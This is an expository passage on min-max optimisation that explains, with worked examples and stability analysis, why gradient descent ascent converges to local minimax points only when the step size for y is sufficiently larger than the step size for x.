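# Why gradient methods need two different step sizes to converge to local minimax points

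## Local minimax points and gradient descent ascent

In a min-max problem, one player picks x to make a function f(x, y) as small as possible, and a second player, who can see x, then picks y to make it as large as possible. The usual way to write this is

min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

John von Neumann published the founding theorem about minimax problems in 1928, and for decades they were studied mainly in game theory and economics. They are now common in machine learning, where x, and sometimes y, represents the weights of a neural network. The standard method there is gradient descent ascent (GDA), which at each iteration takes a small step in x that lowers f and a small step in y that raises it. If both steps use the same step size, GDA can move away from correct solutions and settle at incorrect ones, no matter how small the step size is. Using a larger step size for y than for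 x fixes both problems near well-behaved solutions. Explaining why requires a precise definition of a correct solution and a test for where GDA can settle.

### Two examples and the order of play

In adversarial training, for example, a developer picks the weights x of an image classifier, an adversary who knows those weights picks small changes y to the images, and f measures the classifier's error on the changed images. The developer wants weights that keep this error low even under the most damaging changes.

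In a generative adversarial network (GAN), x holds the weights of a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, and y holds the weights of a discriminator, a network that separates generated images from real ones. The better the separation, the larger f. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, reach the same form from statistics. Many measures of the distance between two probability distributions are themselves maxima over a family of test functions. Minimising the distance between generated and real images is therefore already a min-max problem, and the discriminator is the test function. (Developers often train GANs on a variant in which the two networks have different objectives, and the theory for a single f does not strictly cover that variant.)

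The order of play is part of both problems. An adversary who had to commit to the image changes before seeing the classifier would be a much weaker adversary. In general the player who moves second has the advantage, so for every f

max over y of min over x of f(x, y) ≤ min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal, on suitable domains, when f is convex in x (bowl-shaped for each fixed y) and concave in y (dome-shaped for each fixed x). The order of moves then doesn't affect the value. Neural network objectives have neither property, and the gap can then be as wide as the range of f. Take f(x, y) = sin(x + y). If y comes second, the second player can always choose y to make f equal 1, so the value is 1. If x comes second, the value is −1. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, give an example that is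 linear in y but not convex in x: f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy. When x comes first, it has to be 0, because for any other x the second player can make f arbitrarily large. The value is then 0. When y comes first, the best choice is y = 0, the reply is x = 1 or x = −1, and the value is −1/4.

Solving the max-min problem instead of the min-max problem can cause visible failures. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, cite mode collapse, in which a GAN's generator produces only a few kinds of image. Ian Goodfellow, the lead inventor of GANs, traced it to training that ends at a solution of the max-min problem. In that problem the generator moves second, so it does best by producing only the image that the current discriminator rates as most realistic.

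### Local Nash equilibria

Minimisation is NP-hard for general f, and it is the special case of a min-max problem in which f does not depend on y. So nobody expects an efficient method for finding global min-max solutions, and researchers look for local ones instead. "Local" has only one sensible meaning for a minimum, but at least two for a min-max problem.

The older one is the local Nash equilibrium. A point (x⋆, y⋆) has this property if there is some distance δ > 0 such that

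f(x⋆, y) ≤ f(x⋆, y⋆) ≤ f(x, y⋆)

for every x within δ of x⋆ and every y within δ of y⋆. Neither player can gain by a small move while the other stays put. Early papers on GDA often use a name for this notion that now causes confusion: Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, for instance, write "local min-max" and mean a local Nash equilibrium.

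Second derivatives give a practical test for local Nash equilibria. Let A be the block of second derivatives of f in x alone, B the block in y alone, and C the mixed block, with rows for the coordinates of x and columns for those of y. At a local Nash equilibrium, both gradients are zero, A is positive semidefinite (f does not curve downward in any x direction), and B is negative semidefinite (f does not curve upward in any y direction). Conversely, a stationary point, where both gradients are zero, is a local Nash equilibrium if A is positive definite and B is negative definite, so that f curves strictly upward in x and strictly downward in y. These conditions do not involve C, so they ignore how a change in x alters the best choice of y.

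That omission is serious when the second player does respond. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) use f = sin(x + y) to prove that local Nash equilibria may not exist. The gradient vanishes only where f = 1 or f = −1. Since f depends only on x + y, its curvature in x always equals its curvature in y. Both are −1 where f = 1 and +1 where f = −1. A local Nash equilibrium would need the two curvatures to have opposite signs or both be zero, so no point qualifies. The min-max problem still has a solution, since every x is equally good and y can always be chosen to make f = 1.

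### Local minimax points

Jin and colleagues proposed a definition that keeps the order of play. A point (x⋆, y⋆) is a local minimax point if there are a δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every δ up to δ₀

f(x⋆, y) ≤ f(x⋆, y⋆) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y⋆

whenever x lies within δ of x⋆ and y lies within δ of y⋆. The left-hand inequality is the same as before: y⋆ is a local maximiser when x = x⋆. The change is on the right. Suppose the first player moves x by at most δ, hoping to lower f. The second player may now answer, by moving y anywhere within the response radius h(δ), and the point passes if some answer always brings f back to at least its old value. The radius may be much larger than δ. It only has to shrink to zero along with δ, so that very small moves in x meet very small answers in y and nothing far from the point matters.

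When h(δ) = 0, the second player cannot respond, and the right-hand inequality becomes the one for a local Nash equilibrium. Every local Nash equilibrium is therefore a local minimax point. The converse is false, as Jin and colleagues show with f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin. If y stays at 0, f is −x², so the first player gains by moving in either direction, and the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the second player responds to a move to x by setting y = x, the value becomes 3x², which is above the original 0. The origin is therefore a local minimax point with h(δ) = δ. The points where sin(x + y) = 1 are also local minimax points of sin(x + y), since y can always offset a shift in x and keep the sum unchanged.

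An equivalent definition uses less notation. The point (x⋆, y⋆) is local minimax exactly when y⋆ is a local maximiser of f(x⋆, y) and, for every sufficiently small ε > 0, x⋆ locally minimises the maximum of f(x, y) over all y within ε of y⋆. The neighbourhood on which x⋆ is a minimiser may shrink as ε does. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for continuous f, this shrinking is the only difference between local minimax points and local Nash equilibria. If a single neighbourhood of x⋆ works for every small ε, the point is a local Nash equilibrium.

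Yuri Evtushenko proposed a similar definition in 1974, but it required only that the point solve the global problem within some neighbourhood, and whether a point qualifies can depend on the neighbourhood chosen. Researchers are still refining the newer definition. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, work with "calm" local minimax points, for which the response radius must be proportional to δ. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems*, extend the calm version to problems where the permitted values of y depend on x.

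Local minimax points may also not exist. Jin and colleagues' example is f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, with x and y both between −1 and 1. For each x, f is bowl-shaped in y, so any local maximum in y is at y = 1 or y = −1. When y = 1, the value is 1 − 2x, and y = 1 is a local maximiser for every x below 1. The first player can then lower f by increasing x slightly, and the second player cannot make up the loss with a small change in y, because y = 1 is still the best choice nearby. When y = −1, the value is 1 + 2x, and the first player can lower f by decreasing x, so f has no local minimax point.

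The global problem on this square does have solutions. The largest value over all y is 1 + 2|x|, which is smallest at x = 0, with y = 1 or y = −1. The first player keeps x at 0 because the second player could respond to any move by jumping to the opposite edge, and a local definition excludes such jumps. Global solutions always exist when f is continuous and the domain is closed and bounded, but they need not be local minimax points, or even stationary points, whereas in ordinary minimisation a global minimum is always a local one. Jin and colleagues show that every global solution is also a local minimax point if f is strongly concave in y near each of its local maxima in y and all those local maxima are global.

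### The curvature that remains after y responds

When B is negative definite, the definition reduces to a statement about one function of x. Near x⋆ let r(x) be the second player's best local answer to x. It satisfies ∂f/∂y(x, r(x)) = 0, and because B is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that this equation has exactly one solution near y⋆ and that r is differentiable. Define the envelope function

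φ(x) = f(x, r(x)),

the largest value of f(x, y) over nearby y. A local minimax point is then a point where y⋆ is the best local answer to x⋆ and x⋆ is a local minimum of φ.

The derivatives of φ come from the chain rule. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, set out the key step, which is to differentiate the equation that defines r. This gives Cᵀ + B r′(x) = 0, where r′ is the matrix of derivatives of r, so

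r′(x) = −B⁻¹Cᵀ.

The first derivative of φ is ∂f/∂x + r′(x)ᵀ ∂f/∂y. The second term is zero, because r(x) is a maximiser, and what is left is ∂f/∂x evaluated at (x, r(x)). Differentiating again, and remembering that r(x) moves with x, gives A + C r′(x). The second derivative of φ is therefore

S = A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ.

This matrix is the Schur complement of B in the Hessian of f. It is the curvature in x when y is set to the local maximizer of f for each x. Since B is negative definite, the term −C B⁻¹ Cᵀ can only add upward curvature, and a strong enough interaction between x and y can turn a downward curvature A into an upward curvature S. In the example −x² + 5xy − y², A = −2, B = −2 and C = 5, so S = −2 + 25/2 = 10.5. For fixed x, f is largest at y = 5x/2, and substituting this into f gives φ(x) = 5.25x², whose second derivative is also 10.5.

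The second-order conditions look like those for an ordinary minimum, with S in place of the Hessian. At any local minimax point inside the domain, both gradients vanish and B is negative semidefinite; if B is negative definite, S must be positive semidefinite. Conversely, any stationary point where B is negative definite and S is positive definite is a local minimax point, and such points are called strict. Fiez and Ratliff call them differential Stackelberg equilibria, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which a leader moves before a follower. Every strict local Nash equilibrium is a strict local minimax point, because S is at least as large as A. The crests of sin(x + y) are local minimax points but not strict ones, because φ is constant there and S = 0.

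Fiez and Ratliff cite a result that strictness is generic, meaning that for almost all twice-differentiable f, in a precise sense, every local solution of the leader–follower problem is strict. But this may not cover the objectives people care about, which are not random draws from the space of smooth functions. Chae and colleagues point to over-parameterised networks, which have far more weights than their task needs, as a setting where B may be singular, meaning that f is flat to second order in some y direction. The calm version of the definition also differs from the original only where B is singular. Where B is invertible, the best answer r(x) moves in proportion to x to leading order, so a response radius proportional to δ is always enough.

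### Gradient descent ascent and its flow

The general form of GDA has two parameters, a step size η for y and a ratio τ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (η/τ) ∂f/∂x(xₜ, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η ∂f/∂y(xₜ, yₜ).

When τ = 1, x and y have the same step size, and when τ = 10, the step size for y is ten times that for x. Jin and colleagues observe that when η is small, the method is essentially the same as alternating one descent step in x with τ ascent steps in y, a scheme many practitioners use.

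A point is fixed under these updates exactly when both gradients vanish there. This condition does not depend on the step-size ratio τ, so changing τ cannot create or remove fixed points. It can only change which fixed points attract the method.

As η shrinks towards zero, the path of the iterates approaches the solution of a differential equation, the GDA flow:

dx/dt = −(1/τ) ∂f/∂x,  dy/dt = ∂f/∂y.

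GDA is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for a differential equation, applied to this flow with time step η. The flow is easier to analyse because it depends on τ but not on η. However, analysing the flow doesn't show how small η has to be.

### When a stationary point attracts nearby starts

Close to a stationary point one can replace the gradients by their linear approximations. Let z be the displacement from the point, with the x coordinates stacked above the y coordinates. The flow then becomes dz/dt = Jz, where the Jacobian J has the block rows

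(−A/τ, −C/τ) and (Cᵀ, B).

Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the displacement changes over time like e^{λt}. It shrinks if Re λ < 0 and grows if Re λ > 0, and the imaginary part of λ only makes it rotate. If all the eigenvalues have negative real part, the flow converges to the stationary point from every nearby start, and the point is linearly stable. If at least one eigenvalue has positive real part, the point is unstable.

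This test uses the linear approximation, but its result also holds for the true flow near the point if no eigenvalue has zero real part. Under that condition, the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Fiez and Ratliff use for this purpose, states that a continuous change of coordinates near the point turns the paths of the true flow into those of the linear one. In the borderline case, where some eigenvalue lies on the imaginary axis, the linear test is inconclusive.

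Plain gradient descent never produces rotation because its Jacobian is minus a Hessian, which is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. The mixed blocks enter J with opposite signs because one player descends while the other ascends, so complex eigenvalues are common.

For GDA itself, with a finite step, one iteration multiplies the displacement by I + ηJ. Along an eigenvector of J the multiplier is 1 + ηλ, and the point attracts nearby starts if every multiplier has modulus below 1. Expanding the square gives

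|1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2η Re λ + η²|λ|²,

which is below 1 exactly when

η < −2 Re λ / |λ|².

No positive η satisfies this unless Re λ is negative. So a point that is unstable under the flow is unstable under GDA at every step size, and a point that is linearly stable under the flow is stable under GDA once η is below the smallest of these bounds. Mescheder and colleagues derived the bound in an equivalent form and noted that it becomes small when the imaginary part of λ is large compared with the real part. If q is the ratio of the imaginary part to the real part, the largest stable step size falls like 1/q².

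Let f(x, y) = x²/2 + cxy − y²/2 and τ = 1. The origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium for every c, and the eigenvalues of J are −1 ± ci. Without interaction (c = 0), GDA converges for any η below 2, and η = 1 reaches the solution in one step. With c = 10, the iterates circle the origin as they approach it, and η must be below 2/101, or about 0.02. Even with the best choice of η, which is half that limit, each iteration removes only about half a per cent of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about 140 iterations.

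Papers define linear stability slightly differently. Daskalakis and Panageas count a point as linearly stable even if some multiplier has modulus exactly 1. Others, including Jin and colleagues, add the word "strict" when all multipliers have modulus below 1. Here "linearly stable" always has the strict meaning, since only that version guarantees attraction.

### Why almost every start avoids the unstable points

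GDA can converge to an unstable point, just as a ball can in principle roll up a hill and stop exactly at the top. Daskalakis and Panageas proved that, for GDA with a shared step size, the set of starting points from which this happens has zero volume. If we draw the starting point at random from any continuous distribution, the probability that GDA converges to an unstable point is therefore zero.

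The first part of the argument concerns starts close to the unstable point. At least one multiplier at that point has modulus above 1, so each iteration stretches the displacement in the corresponding directions. A run can stay close only if its displacement has essentially no component in those directions. The starts that meet this condition form a thin set, like a curve in a plane or a sheet in three-dimensional space. The centre-stable manifold theorem makes this exact for the nonlinear method by showing that all the starts from which GDA stays near the point forever lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension than the whole space. Such a surface has zero volume.

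A run from far away might still land on the surface after some number of steps, T. To exclude this, Daskalakis and Panageas show that the GDA update is a local diffeomorphism, meaning that near every point it is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Such a map cannot send a region of positive volume onto a surface of zero volume. The update is a local diffeomorphism if its Jacobian, I + ηJ, is invertible everywhere, which holds unless −1/η is an eigenvalue of J at some point. If L bounds the curvature of f, no eigenvalue of J is larger than L in modulus, so η < 1/L is enough. For each T, then, the starting points that land on the surface after T steps have zero volume. There are countably many values of T, and countably many neighbourhoods suffice to cover all the unstable points, even if those points form a continuum. A countable union of sets of zero volume has zero volume, so the set of starting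 points that ever land on such a surface does too.

Unequal step sizes change little in this proof. Chae and colleagues use a general version by Jason Lee and colleagues, which requires only a continuously differentiable update whose Jacobian is invertible everywhere. Raising τ above 1 scales down the x rows of J, so the bound L still holds and η < 1/L remains sufficient. Jin and colleagues state the result in this form for GDA with a step-size ratio.

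The theorem does not bound how long GDA can stay near an unstable point before leaving, nor does it guarantee that GDA converges, since the iterates may cycle or run off to infinity. A stable point is also only guaranteed to attract iterates that start close enough to it. Daskalakis and Panageas built a random polynomial in ten variables with a strict local Nash equilibrium at the origin and ran GDA from 10,000 random starts; 79.3% of the runs reached the origin.

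If GDA does converge from a random start, its limit is a stationary point where no multiplier has modulus above 1. Except in borderline cases, all the eigenvalues of J at that point have negative real part. A strict local minimax point is a stationary point where B is negative definite and S is positive definite. Both conditions depend on the blocks A, B and C, but only the eigenvalue condition also depends on τ. At τ = 1, a point can satisfy either condition without the other.

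## Why one shared step size fails, however small it is

### Reversing the order of play leaves the iterates unchanged

Take a min-max problem for f and reverse the roles. Now y moves first and minimises −f, and x sees y and then maximises −f:

min over y of max over x of −f(x, y).

The solutions of this problem are the solutions of the max-min problem for f, in which x answers y. Suppose we run GDA on it with one step size η for both variables. The minimiser y steps down in −f, which is a step up in f. The maximiser x steps up in −f, which is a step down in f. The updates are therefore

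xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η ∂f/∂x(xₜ, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η ∂f/∂y(xₜ, yₜ),

and these are also the updates for the original problem. From the same start, the two runs visit the same points.

GDA with τ = 1 therefore cannot converge to exactly the local minimax points of every function. If it did, it would also converge to exactly the local maximin points, the local solutions when the order of play is reversed, and the two sets would be equal for every f. But they differ for f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². The origin is a strict local minimax point of this function but not a local maximin point, because x = 0 maximises f(x, 0) = −x² instead of minimising it.

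A stationary point is a strict local maximin point if A is positive definite and B − CᵀA⁻¹C is negative definite. A point that is a strict solution for both orders of play has A positive definite and B negative definite, so it is a strict local Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every strict local Nash equilibrium is a strict solution for both orders. Any other strict solution is correct for only one order. If GDA with a shared step size converges to such a point, it gives a wrong answer for the other order, and if it doesn't, it misses a correct answer for the order that the point solves.

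This argument applies to any method that updates x and y by the same rule apart from the sign. Zhang and colleagues studied several such methods: momentum, which adds part of the previous move to the current one; extragradient, which takes a trial step and then updates from the original point with the gradient found at the trial point; and optimistic gradient descent, which doubles the current gradient step and subtracts the previous one. None of them converges to the origin of −3x² + 4xy − y² when x and y share all their settings, although the origin is a strict local minimax point with S = 2. The only eigenvalue of the Jacobian J there is 2, so GDA multiplies a displacement along the eigenvector by 1 + 2η at each iteration, and extragradient multiplies it by 1 + 2η + 4η². Symmetry can also slow convergence. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (2025) proves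 that methods which treat x and y differently can converge strictly faster than any symmetric gradient-based method.

### A correct solution that repels GDA

Consider

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2.

For fixed x, the best y is 2x, and substituting it gives φ(x) = x², which has a strict minimum at x = 0. The origin is therefore a strict local minimax point. Here A = −2, B = −1, C = 2 and S = 2.

With a shared step size, the Jacobian of the flow has rows (2, −2) and (2, −1). Its eigenvalues are (1 ± i√7)/2, with real part 1/2 and squared modulus 2. One iteration of GDA therefore multiplies the squared length of a displacement, measured along the eigenvectors, by

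|1 + ηλ|² = 1 + η + 2η².

This is above 1 for every positive η, so GDA spirals away from the solution whatever the step size.

With τ = 4 the rows are (1/2, −1/2) and (2, −1), and the eigenvalues are (−1 ± i√7)/4. The squared growth factor is now

1 − η/2 + η²/2,

which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. It is smallest at η = 1/2, where it equals 0.875. The table follows both versions with η = 1/2 from the point (1, 2).

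| Iteration | (x, y) with τ = 1 | Distance from the origin | (x, y) with τ = 4 | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 2.00 | (0.75, 2) | 2.14 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 2.24 | (0.44, 1.75) | 1.80 |
| 3 | (−5, −1.5) | 5.22 | (0.11, 1.31) | 1.32 |
| 4 | (−8.5, −5.75) | 10.26 | (−0.19, 0.77) | 0.79 |
| 8 | (8.97, −15.11) | 17.57 | (−0.62, −1.03) | 1.20 |
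| 16 | (−465.61, −158.88) | 491.97 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.60 |

The first few rows show what goes wrong. At the start, y = 2 is the best answer to x = 1, so the gradient in x equals the slope of φ, and with τ = 1 the first step takes x straight to its correct value of 0. But y is still at 2, where the best answer would now be 0. The gradient in x at (0, 2) is 4, which sends x on to −2. There the best answer is y = −4, but y has only reached 1, and the gradient in x is 6. The term −x² then drives x further out, and y never catches up in time to stop it. With τ = 4, x moves a quarter as far at each step and y follows closely enough. (The distance in the last column rises between iterations 4 and 8 because the path is an elliptical spiral, not a circular one. By iteration 32 it is down to 0.11.)

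Reducing η only slows the divergence. With τ = 1 and η = 0.01, the distance from the origin doubles about every 137 iterations in the long run. Shrinking η over time does not help, since the growth factor is above 1 for every step size.

Many programs update x first and then compute the gradient in y at the new x. These alternating updates treat the two variables differently, but the difference is of order η² per iteration and disappears in the flow. In this example, the alternating method's two multipliers have product (1 + 2η)(1 − η), which is above 1 for every η below 1/2, so at least one has magnitude above 1 and the method diverges. Alternating GDA converges here for η between 1/2 and 1, but those steps are too large for the flow to describe.

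### The threshold for one x and one y

The ratio that a problem needs is easy to find when x and y are single numbers. Write

f(x, y) = ax²/2 + cxy + by²/2.

The Jacobian has rows (−a/τ, −c/τ) and (c, b). Fiez and Ratliff use the standard test for such a matrix: both eigenvalues have negative real part exactly when the trace, which is their sum, is negative and the determinant, which is their product, is positive. Here

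trace = b − a/τ,  determinant = (c² − ab)/τ = −bS/τ.

At a strict local minimax point, b < 0 and S > 0, so the determinant is positive at every ratio. Only the trace can cause trouble. If a is also negative, the trace is |a|/τ − |b|, and GDA converges for small enough η exactly when

τ > |a|/|b|.

If a is zero or positive, the trace is negative at every ratio.

The trace is the rate at which the flow expands areas in the (x, y) plane. The downward curvature in x pushes displacements outwards at the rate |a|/τ, and the curvature in y pulls them inwards at the rate |b|. The interaction c turns displacements in one direction into displacements in the other, so both are subject to a mixture of the two rates. Raising τ weakens the outward push without changing the inward pull.

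The threshold on τ does not depend on the interaction coefficient c. But c determines whether the origin is a solution at all, since S > 0 requires c² > ab when a and b are negative. It also limits the step size, because η must be below (τ|b| − |a|)/(c² − ab) when the eigenvalues are complex. For −x² + 2xy − y²/2, that limit is 1 at τ = 4 but only 0.05 at τ = 2.1, so a ratio just above the threshold works only with very small steps.

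The rule gives very different results for functions that look alike. For each of the four functions below, the origin is a strict local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium.

| f(x, y) | a | b | S | GDA converges for small η if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.11 | τ > 0.25 |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | −2 | −2 | 10.5 | τ > 1 |
| −x² + 2xy − y²/2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | τ > 2 |
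| −3x² + 4xy − y² | −6 | −2 | 2 | τ > 3 |

The function −x² + 5xy − y² is on the borderline of stability at τ = 1. The matrix of its linear flow has zero trace and eigenvalues ±i√21, so the flow circles the origin forever. GDA spirals outwards for any step size η > 0, because its squared growth factor per step is 1 + 21η².

Daskalakis and Panageas proved that every strict local Nash equilibrium attracts GDA when the shared step size is small enough. They also introduced the function −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2 to show that GDA can converge to a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium. That point is a strict local minimax point, so it is a correct solution to the min-max problem, although this looked like a fault at the time. For other functions, GDA can converge to points that are neither local Nash equilibria nor local minimax points.

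### Wrong points that attract GDA

Reverse the sign of −x² + 2xy − y²/2, and then the sign of y. The result is

f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2.

At x = 0, f equals y²/2, so y = 0 is the second player's worst choice, and a small move in either direction would raise f. The origin therefore fails the simplest requirement for a local minimax point. Yet it attracts GDA for every τ below 2, because the trace, 1 − 2/τ, is then negative and the determinant, 2/τ, is positive. With a shared step size (τ = 1), the eigenvalues are (−1 ± i√7)/2 and the squared growth factor is 1 − η + 2η², which is below 1 for every η below 1/2.

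GDA converges here because changes in x reverse the growth of y. When y moves away from 0, the y term in its gradient, 2x + y, pushes it further out. But x moves towards −y, the value that minimises f for that y, and f curves twice as steeply in x as in y. As x approaches −y, the gradient in y changes sign and pushes y back. If x were fixed first and y then chosen to maximise f, y would go to infinity, so the origin does not solve the min-max problem. It solves the max-min problem, because minimising f over x gives −y²/2, which is largest at y = 0. Goodfellow blamed such solutions for mode collapse.

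*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that this is not an isolated case. In the notation used here, the origin attracts GDA with a shared step size whenever a > b > 0 and c² > ab. In every such case the origin is a strict local minimum in y, so it is neither a local Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point. Mazumdar and colleagues consider convergence to such points undesirable, because at least one player could gain by a small move that the gradient method does not make. They suggest that such points may explain some of the difficulty of training GANs, but this is a conjecture, since their experiments use linear-quadratic games, a standard test problem in control, rather than GANs.

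One might still hope that every attracting point solves the problem for one order of play or the other. Jin and colleagues ruled this out by combining two pairs of variables that do not interact. For τ = 1 their function is

f = (x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2) + (−x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²).

The part in x₁ and y₁ is the function discussed above. The origin is not a local minimax point because y₁ is at a minimum there, and it is not a local maximin point because x₂ is at a maximum of −x₂²/2. But the second part, −x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂², has a strict local minimax point at the origin with a threshold of 1/2, so GDA at τ = 1 converges to the origin in this part as well. All four eigenvalues have real part −1/2, and GDA converges to a point that is neither local minimax nor local maximin.

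The (x₁, y₁) part is stable for ratios τ below 2 and the (x₂, y₂) part for τ above 1/2, so the origin attracts GDA only between those values. Fiez and Ratliff placed a scaled copy of this function inside a polynomial with three stationary points. Two are strict local Nash equilibria, which attract GDA at every ratio. The third is the origin, which still attracts GDA at τ = 1 but repels it for every τ above 2. GDA with one shared step size can therefore converge to a wrong point even when the function also has correct solutions.

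### No fixed ratio works for every function

In these examples a ratio slightly above 2 or 3 would be enough, which might suggest using a generous value such as τ = 10 for everything. Jin and colleagues proved that no fixed ratio is safe. For any τ, take

f(x, y) = −x² + (2/√τ)xy − y²/(2τ).

For every τ, the origin is a strict local minimax point with φ(x) = x². Here a = −2 and b = −1/τ, so the threshold is 2τ, twice the ratio in use. At τ = 10, GDA needs a ratio above 20 to converge to the origin. Changing the signs of the two squared terms gives x² + (2/√τ)xy + y²/(2τ). The origin is then a minimum in y, but GDA is attracted to it at every ratio below 2τ. The four-variable example has a similar version for each τ. So at every fixed ratio, there are functions for which GDA misses a correct solution, others for which it converges to a wrong one, and others for which it converges to a point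 that is wrong for both orders of play.

We can see why by measuring y in units of √τ, so that y = √τ·u and g(x, u) = f(x, √τ·u). One iteration of GDA on f with ratio τ is then one iteration on g with the shared step size η/τ. Stretching y does not change which points are solutions, so the strict local minimax points of f correspond to those of g. Every fixed ratio is therefore a shared step size in other units, and stretching y by √τ turns any counterexample to a shared step size into a counterexample to the ratio τ.

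This also means that whether a shared step size (τ = 1) works can depend on a choice of scale that has nothing to do with the problem. If a programmer rewrites a model so that each number in y is ten times larger and f is otherwise the same, GDA with unchanged step sizes behaves as if τ had fallen by a factor of 100.

These counterexamples use a different function for each ratio. For any single strict local minimax point, a large enough ratio works. A similar limit applies to guarantees over a whole class of functions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) studies GDA with noisy gradients on functions that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition in y. This condition means that the gradient in y is small only where f is close to its maximum over y. The paper rules out a uniform guarantee for ratios that grow more slowly than κ², where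 the condition number κ compares the largest curvature of f with the strength of the PŁ condition.

Chae and colleagues asked more broadly whether any method that uses only gradients and function values converges only to local minimax points. As of November 2026, the question had a partial answer. Hu and Simchi-Levi had found such a method for calm local minimax points, assuming that the full Hessian is invertible at every stationary point and that at least one calm local minimax point exists.

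### Why a shared step size often works anyway

Many people run GDA with equal step sizes and get good results. One reason is that strict local Nash equilibria attract GDA at every ratio, including τ = 1, if η is small enough. For example, if f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, its only stationary point is a strict local Nash equilibrium, so a shared step size is enough.

Jin and colleagues prove this by splitting the Jacobian in two. First rescale x by √τ, which does not change the eigenvalues. The Jacobian then has the block rows

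(−A/τ, −C/√τ) and (Cᵀ/√τ, B).

The diagonal blocks form a symmetric matrix P, and the mixed blocks form an antisymmetric matrix Q, one that changes sign when transposed. For a displacement w, made up of a rescaled x part u and a y part v, half the squared length changes along the linear flow at the rate

wᵀPw + wᵀQw.

The second term is always zero, because the two mixed blocks contribute −uᵀCv/√τ and +vᵀCᵀu/√τ, which cancel. An antisymmetric matrix can rotate a displacement but cannot lengthen or shorten it. What remains is

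wᵀPw = −uᵀAu/τ + vᵀBv.

At a strict local Nash equilibrium, A is positive definite and B is negative definite, so this quantity is negative for every nonzero displacement. Every displacement keeps shrinking, so all the eigenvalues must have negative real part. This holds however strong the interaction C is, though a strong interaction still requires a small η.

At other local minimax points, A may have a direction u of downward curvature. In the same calculation, −uᵀAu/τ is then positive, so displacements along u grow at first. Whether they eventually shrink depends on how quickly the interaction turns them towards y and how strongly y damps them. With one x and one y, they shrink if |a|/τ < |b|. A shared step size (τ = 1) therefore also works at local minimax points that are not Nash equilibria if the downward curvature is weaker in x than in y.

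The Nash result requires a strict equilibrium and a zero-sum game. The bilinear function xy has a local Nash equilibrium at the origin, but it is not strict. A and B are zero there, so nothing damps the rotation, and *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) proves that GDA with equal step sizes diverges on every nonzero bilinear function. The game must be zero-sum because the cancellation relies on one player descending f while the other ascends it. Mazumdar and colleagues show that strict Nash equilibria can repel gradient methods in other games, which include the GAN variants with two objectives. For instance, if both players minimise x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2, neither can gain by moving alone from the origin, but the eigenvalues there are −3 and 1.

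The result also does not imply that a run which converges has found a Nash equilibrium. With a shared step size, the limit could be any of the wrong points above, and distinguishing them from a solution requires checking the second derivatives there. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, removed the wrong points with a different method, local symplectic surgery, whose only attracting fixed points are local Nash equilibria. However, this also excludes some solutions of min-max problems. The function −x² + 2xy − y²/2 has a solution at the origin but no local Nash equilibrium, so their method has no attracting fixed point on this function.

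## How a large step-size ratio picks out local minimax points

A method that updates x and y by the same rule behaves the same way on a min-max problem and the corresponding max-min problem. Taking much larger steps in y than in x breaks this symmetry in favor of the min-max problem. y climbs to its local best response r(x) while x barely moves, so GDA approximates the min-max order of play, in which x moves first and y responds.

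### When y keeps up, x descends φ

At y = r(x), the partial derivative ∂f/∂x equals the slope of the envelope function φ. So as long as y stays close to r(x), the steps in x are approximately gradient descent on φ with step size η/τ. Jin and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of their definition. They say that with a large ratio, GDA can move y a long way while x changes very little, so it finds an approximate local maximum in y after any small change in x.

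The function f = −x² + 2xy − y²/2, for which r(x) = 2x and φ(x) = x², shows this. Start at (1, 0) with τ = 100 and η = 1/2. At first y is far below r(x), so x moves away from 0, from 1 to 1.010 in two iterations. By then y has reached 1.51, and x starts to decrease. After five iterations y is 1.94 and x is 0.989. Both then shrink, with y close to 2x, and after 100 iterations they are at (0.37, 0.75). Gradient descent on x² from x = 1 with the same step size, η/τ = 0.005, also reaches 0.37 after 100 iterations.

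The same reasoning explains why GDA with a large step-size ratio stops converging to points that are not local minimax. With a shared step size, GDA converges to the origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2, where y is at a minimum, because x moves fast enough to reverse the growth of y. With a large ratio, x is too slow to do this, and y moves away from the origin. At other points that are not local minimax, y is at a strict local maximum but φ curves downward in some direction. There y stays close to r(x), so x descends φ and moves away from the point.

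### The eigenvalues split into a fast and a slow group

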